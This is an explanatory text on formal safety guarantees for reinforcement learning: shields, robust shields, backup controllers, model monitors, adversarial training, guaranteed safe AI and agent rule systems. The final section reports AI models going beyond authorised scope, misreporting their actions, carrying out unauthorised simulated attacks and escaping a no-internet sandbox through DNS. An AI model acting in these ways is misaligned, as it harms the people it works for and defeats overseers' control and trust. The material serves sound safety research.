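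The braking proof uses the true distance and speed, but the filter receives measurements. If the distance reading can be up to 2 metres too long and the speed reading up to 1 metre per second too low, the filter can plan for the worst combination. At a measured 20 metres per second, it assumes 21 and requires $44.1 + 2 = 46.1$ metres instead of 40. This works only if the errors have a known limit, and no safety margin helps if the camera doesn't register the wall at all.

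Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach for agents that learn from images. Before training, they built an object detector that locates everything relevant to safety. A monitor then uses those positions to check each action against a rule proved with a theorem prover. If the action is unsafe, the monitor replaces it with a random safe one. The agent still sees the whole image, so it can learn about objects that matter only for reward.

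They compared PPO with and without the monitor:

| Task | Violations in training, PPO alone | Violations with monitor | Reward, PPO alone | Reward with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X's and avoiding O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

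In the cleaning task, the agent could get more reward by hitting an obstacle because the collision created new messes to clean up. The monitor blocked that strategy without changing the reward function.

The proof assumes that the detector locates every relevant object to within a known distance $\epsilon$. This was realistic here because the graphics were simple. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on synthetic images, made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. Nobody can guarantee such a limit for a camera in traffic, where a dirty lens or low sun may hide a pedestrian completely. The researchers suggest testing the detector against deliberately misleading images as a next step.

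Even perfect sensors may not show everything. Suppose a vehicle is too close to an obstacle to stop, and fog hides whether the obstacle is just left or just right of its path. Each possible state has a safe action, which is to steer away from the obstacle, but no single action is safe in both. A shield under partial observation therefore has to work with the set of states that the vehicle might be in. A model with only 20 states can have over a million such sets.

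Most earlier work ignored this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) lists several approaches that combine reinforcement learning with formal verification and notes that none accounts for partial observability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that computing policies for partially observable models is hard or even undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case). Shields are still possible for some non-trivial examples because they can be conservative, forbidding more actions than necessary.

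### Harms that nobody listed

The invariant $d \ge 0$ covers only collisions with the wall. A vehicle that brakes at full strength may throw a standing passenger to the floor or cause the car behind to run into it, and still satisfy the invariant at every step. A designer can add these harms to the failure set, but only after thinking of them. The designer may then have to recompute the safe set, because avoiding one harm can make another harder to avoid. For example, if passengers can tolerate a deceleration of only 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

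A failure set learned from data can also be wrong because the data stop short of the failures. When engineers collect data with a real robot, someone usually stops it just before a collision. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such data contain dangerous states that look safe. A method that treats all recorded states as equally safe will learn the wrong boundary.

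One proposed remedy is to describe the constraint in ordinary language and have a language model turn it into code that labels unsafe states somewhat conservatively. The method checks the code against the few unsafe examples available, at most 100, and then uses a learned dynamics model to simulate crashes missing from the data. This reduced violations on Safety Gymnasium tasks, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the language model can only formalise harms that the description mentions. The main theorem also requires the set of learned models to contain the true dynamics, which is rarely the case in practice, according to the paper.

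### When no safe action is left

The filter's proof covers only runs that start in the safe set and stay within the modelled behaviour. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, is already in a dangerous state. A correct filter never lets the vehicle drive into that state, but if a pallet falls off a lorry 30 metres ahead, the vehicle is in the same situation and the proof no longer applies.

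*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can't exist if no action is safe, and that the practical solution is to lower the requirement. Full braking would still halve the speed at impact, which reduces the energy of the crash by three-quarters, but swerving into an empty lane, if there is one, might be better still. Choosing the least harmful action requires a ranking of harms, which a failure set doesn't contain.

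A designer can also include sudden obstacles in the class $E$, such as pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars. The filter then has to assume that any parked car could hide a pedestrian. If the vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the filter must limit its speed to $\sqrt{2 \cdot 5 \cdot 10} = 10$ metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, whenever a parked car is 10 metres ahead.

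### Shields for a set of models

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) weakens the requirement for an exact model by estimating an interval for each transition probability from samples. It then builds the shield as if an opponent picked the least favourable values within those intervals.

The guarantee depends on all the true probabilities lying within the intervals, which they do with a chosen confidence, 95% in the experiments. If they do, every policy that the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation at or below a limit $p$, both during and after training. The proof does not cover the remaining 5% of cases.

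The shield enforces the limit with a *violation budget*, which is the probability of failure that the rest of the run may still use. In the earlier puzzle, the limit was 10% and action B caused a crash 6% of the time. If the agent chooses B, the budget $y$ for the runs that survive must satisfy

$$0.06 \times 1 + 0.94\,y \le 0.10$$

so $y$ is at most about 0.043. A second B would need 0.06, so the shield blocks it. If the samples show only that B's risk lies between 4% and 8%, the shield calculates with 8%, and the remaining budget is about 0.022. If the interval extends above 10%, the shield never allows B.

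This shield is also *optimal* for the set of models, under mild conditions, because it permits every policy that is safe for all of them. Heck and colleagues showed that no shield at the junction could keep every agent within the limit without blocking some safe ones. Their result doesn't apply here because the agent now has to divide its budget among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur. At the junction, it must commit its 50% to the left road or the right road, so the shield no longer has to account for what the agent would have done on the other one.

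Narrow confidence intervals require many samples. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the intervals must hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence. After 20,000 trials of an action without a crash, the upper bound on its crash probability would still be about 0.05%. If the agent needs that action 1,000 times in a run, the shield has to use an upper bound of about 41% on the risk of a crash. Engineers who know that the action cannot cause a crash can set the probability of that transition to zero. Otherwise, the method needs a known minimum for all positive transition probabilities, which is the same kind of prior knowledge that makes safe learning possible.

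Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With too few samples, they sometimes could not build a shield that met the limit. When they could, the shield met the required safety level, and its reward approached that of a shield built with the true probabilities as the number of samples increased. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high reward but frequently violated the limit when samples were few. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a low failure rate, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof.

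The samples also came from a simulator of the environment. If a company samples from a simulator with dry roads and deploys the agent in the rain, the 95% confidence applies only to driving on dry roads.

### Learning the dynamics behind a backup controller

For continuous systems, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, let the shield learn the dynamics while the agent trains. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, which grows where data are scarce. Before each action, the shield does the following:

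1. It predicts where the action would lead, as an ellipsoid of likely states.
2. It continues the prediction for a fixed number of steps, with a simple backup controller in charge.
3. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the permitted region and the last one lies in a set where the backup controller is known to be safe.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

If each check is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, a run of $T$ steps stays safe with probability at least $1 - \sum_t \epsilon_t$. For a simulated hopping robot with $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 90%. The bound also requires the learned model to be well calibrated, which holds with probability $1-\delta$, and the true uncertainty to be approximately Gaussian.

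The trained and shielded agents were safe in all test runs on ten tasks, including balancing a pole and steering past obstacles, while the theoretical lower bounds on safety ranged from 90% to 99%. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model was calibrated, so the method would still have been risky on a real machine. The agents' own policies remained unsafe without the shield.

On the hopping task, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action and kept the robot perfectly safe. The robot received the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright and apparently nothing for moving forward.

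Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that someone supplies the backup controller and its safe set in advance. For the hopper, they derived the controller from the simulator's dynamics near a standing position. The method therefore needs a model of only a small region in which a simple controller works, rather than of everything the robot might do. This would be reasonable for the vehicle, because engineers understand braking to a standstill much better than overtaking in traffic. If a robot can't stay safe by stopping, finding a large enough safe region may be the hardest part.

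### Detecting that the conditions have changed

The operational design domain lists the assumptions of a proof. For the vehicle, it might require brakes that deliver at least 4 metres per second squared, distance readings accurate to within 2 metres, and no obstacle that appears inside the stopping distance. The operator can use this list to see where the guarantee applies, but the vehicle also needs a way to detect when it has left those conditions.

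Hunt and colleagues describe earlier work by Fulton and Platzer that used two monitors. A *controller monitor* checks that each action is safe according to the model. A *model monitor* compares what happens next with the model's predictions. For example, if the model predicts that a tenth of a second of full braking will slow the vehicle by at least 0.4 metres per second, but it slows by only 0.3, the model is wrong.

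That alarm can come too late. With a filter built for $b = 4$, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second may wait until it is 50 metres from the wall to brake. If the road allows a deceleration of only 3, the monitor detects the problem within a tenth of a second, but the vehicle still hits the wall at 10 metres per second. Gentle braking earlier wouldn't have revealed the problem, because both wet and dry roads allow a deceleration of 2.

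The alarm is useful only if it comes while the vehicle can still stop under the new conditions. In this example, it must come at least 66.7 metres from the wall, or 86.7 metres if the response takes a second. A rain sensor might give enough warning, as might a short brake test at a safe distance. The fallback also needs its own proof for the wider range of conditions, because it will operate when the original proof no longer applies.

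A monitor can reduce the term in the earlier collision risk calculation that covers conditions outside the proof. If the vehicle meets an unexpectedly slippery road once in 100,000 hours and the monitor warns in time in 99% of those cases, the term falls from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$ per hour. Engineers need data from these rare slippery roads to support the 99% figure. If the monitor uses the same camera as the agent, low sun may cause both to fail.

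### Catastrophes without a written failure set

A vehicle has equations of motion and a fairly short list of ways to crash, but an agent built on a language model may read email, write software and run commands on other computers. Its environment includes people and other companies' systems, and nobody has a complete model of these or a full list of the harms the agent could cause.

*Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposed replacing the written failure set with an "oracle", such as a quality analyst. Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. During training, the oracle can examine any record of observations and actions, including an invented one, and label it catastrophic or not. There is no time to consult the oracle during use. The goal is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

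With unlimited access to the oracle, a program can run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If it finds a catastrophic record, it adds the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. This process ends if the agent is a competent learner, but the search is impossibly long. With only ten possible observations per step, an environment can produce $10^{100}$ sequences in 100 steps.

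Christiano's practical alternative is *adversarial training*. A second agent plays the environment and earns a reward for leading the first agent into a catastrophe. Once this adversary has failed often enough, a real episode begins. The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano says the approach has serious problems, and he doesn't expect it to work on its own.

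One commenter on Christiano's post questioned his assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever nature does. If nature can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions. Christiano's description partly answers this, because the oracle should label a record catastrophic only if the agent made a very bad decision and its observations were plausible. But the plausibility condition then limits which environments count, as the class $E$ does, and the oracle has to judge decisions instead of outcomes. Christiano acknowledges that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. The judge would then have to be a team of people and AI more competent than the agent.

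*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) tested adversarial training on a small scale. Researchers trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets injured, while people searched for injuries it missed, some using a software tool. Training on these examples roughly doubled the time people needed to find new failures, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool. The classifier became more robust, but people could still find failures, so the training fell far short of a worst-case guarantee.

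Adversarial training also needs a phase in which failures do no harm. *Online Learning 2*, which describes when an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, warns that failures are no longer harmless if an AI system can escape its training simulation.

Formal verification could replace the search for failures, but it needs a specification that a program can evaluate. One idea is to train a slow, reliable model of the judge and prove that the fast agent's judgments of what is unacceptable always match the model's. The slow model wouldn't need to run while the agent acts. But verification may have to evaluate the specification far more often than training does, and the slow model could have learned the judge's standards incorrectly.

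### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the structure of a safety proof to advanced AI in general. Their proposal has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't.

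For the vehicle, the three parts would be the equations of motion, the condition $d \ge 0$, and the proof that the controller preserves $v^2 \le 2bd$. It is unclear whether anyone can supply the same parts for a system that designs drugs or runs a company.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that formal proofs can't guarantee safety against the most worrying threats from AI, such as engineered diseases. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusion applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. He considers these threats too complex to model in enough detail, and doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

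The 2024 proposal already addresses part of this objection. Its world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the intended use. A braking proof, for instance, can ignore the chemistry of brake pads if it assumes a low enough $b$. The model can also include uncertainty, as the shields for sets of models do. The proposal's supporters hope that AI systems will help people write better models, though someone would still have to check those models against reality.

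Checking an AI system's output instead of the system itself is convincing when the output is narrow. For example, a very complex system could design a braking controller, and a verifier could check the controller without analysing the system that designed it. For an agent that sends messages to people, a cautious model of those people would have to allow for almost any response. If the proof had to cover every such response, the agent would probably be unable to send most messages. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because "cause no serious harm" has no agreed mathematical definition.

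### Rules for language-model agents

A less ambitious approach is to enforce particular rules on an agent's actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as "when the agent is about to delete a file outside the project folder, ask the user". A program checks every action against the rules before it takes effect.

In the reported tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions in tasks for robot-like agents. The checks took milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robot-like agents, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but the rules detected only 71% of the hazards.

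A rule that forbids a specific action works like a shield that doesn't look ahead. It can reliably block that action, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will still have a safe option at the next step. It can also fail to block other ways of reaching the same result. For example, an agent forbidden to delete files might run a permitted script that deletes them. The designer could forbid all scripts, but much of the agent's work may depend on them.

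### "Stay within the authorised scope"

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it also misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

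"The agent never acts outside its authorised scope" has the form of a safety invariant, because one unauthorised action is enough to violate it. A program could track permissions that a user grants or withdraws, just as it can track a timer. Labelling each action as authorised or unauthorised is harder. A user who asks an agent to fix a program that keeps crashing probably expects it to edit the program's code, but may or may not want it to install new software, change a shared setting or contact another developer. Whether those actions are authorised depends on what this user would accept, which is not recorded in the state of the computer.

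A designer can avoid the ambiguity by forbidding everything the user hasn't listed, but the agent then has to stop and ask at every unexpected obstacle. OpenAI was trying to reduce this tendency to give up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at finishing tasks, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles.

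An explicit list of what is in scope gives no guarantee if it is only an instruction. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it attacked simulated targets even though its instructions said anything not listed was out of scope. In its reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged that an action was out of scope and then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected the simulation, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

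Software outside the model can enforce a list more strictly, for example by blocking connections to unlisted computers, but it has to cover every route. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI was supposed to work without internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it reached a public chatbot through a weakness in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.
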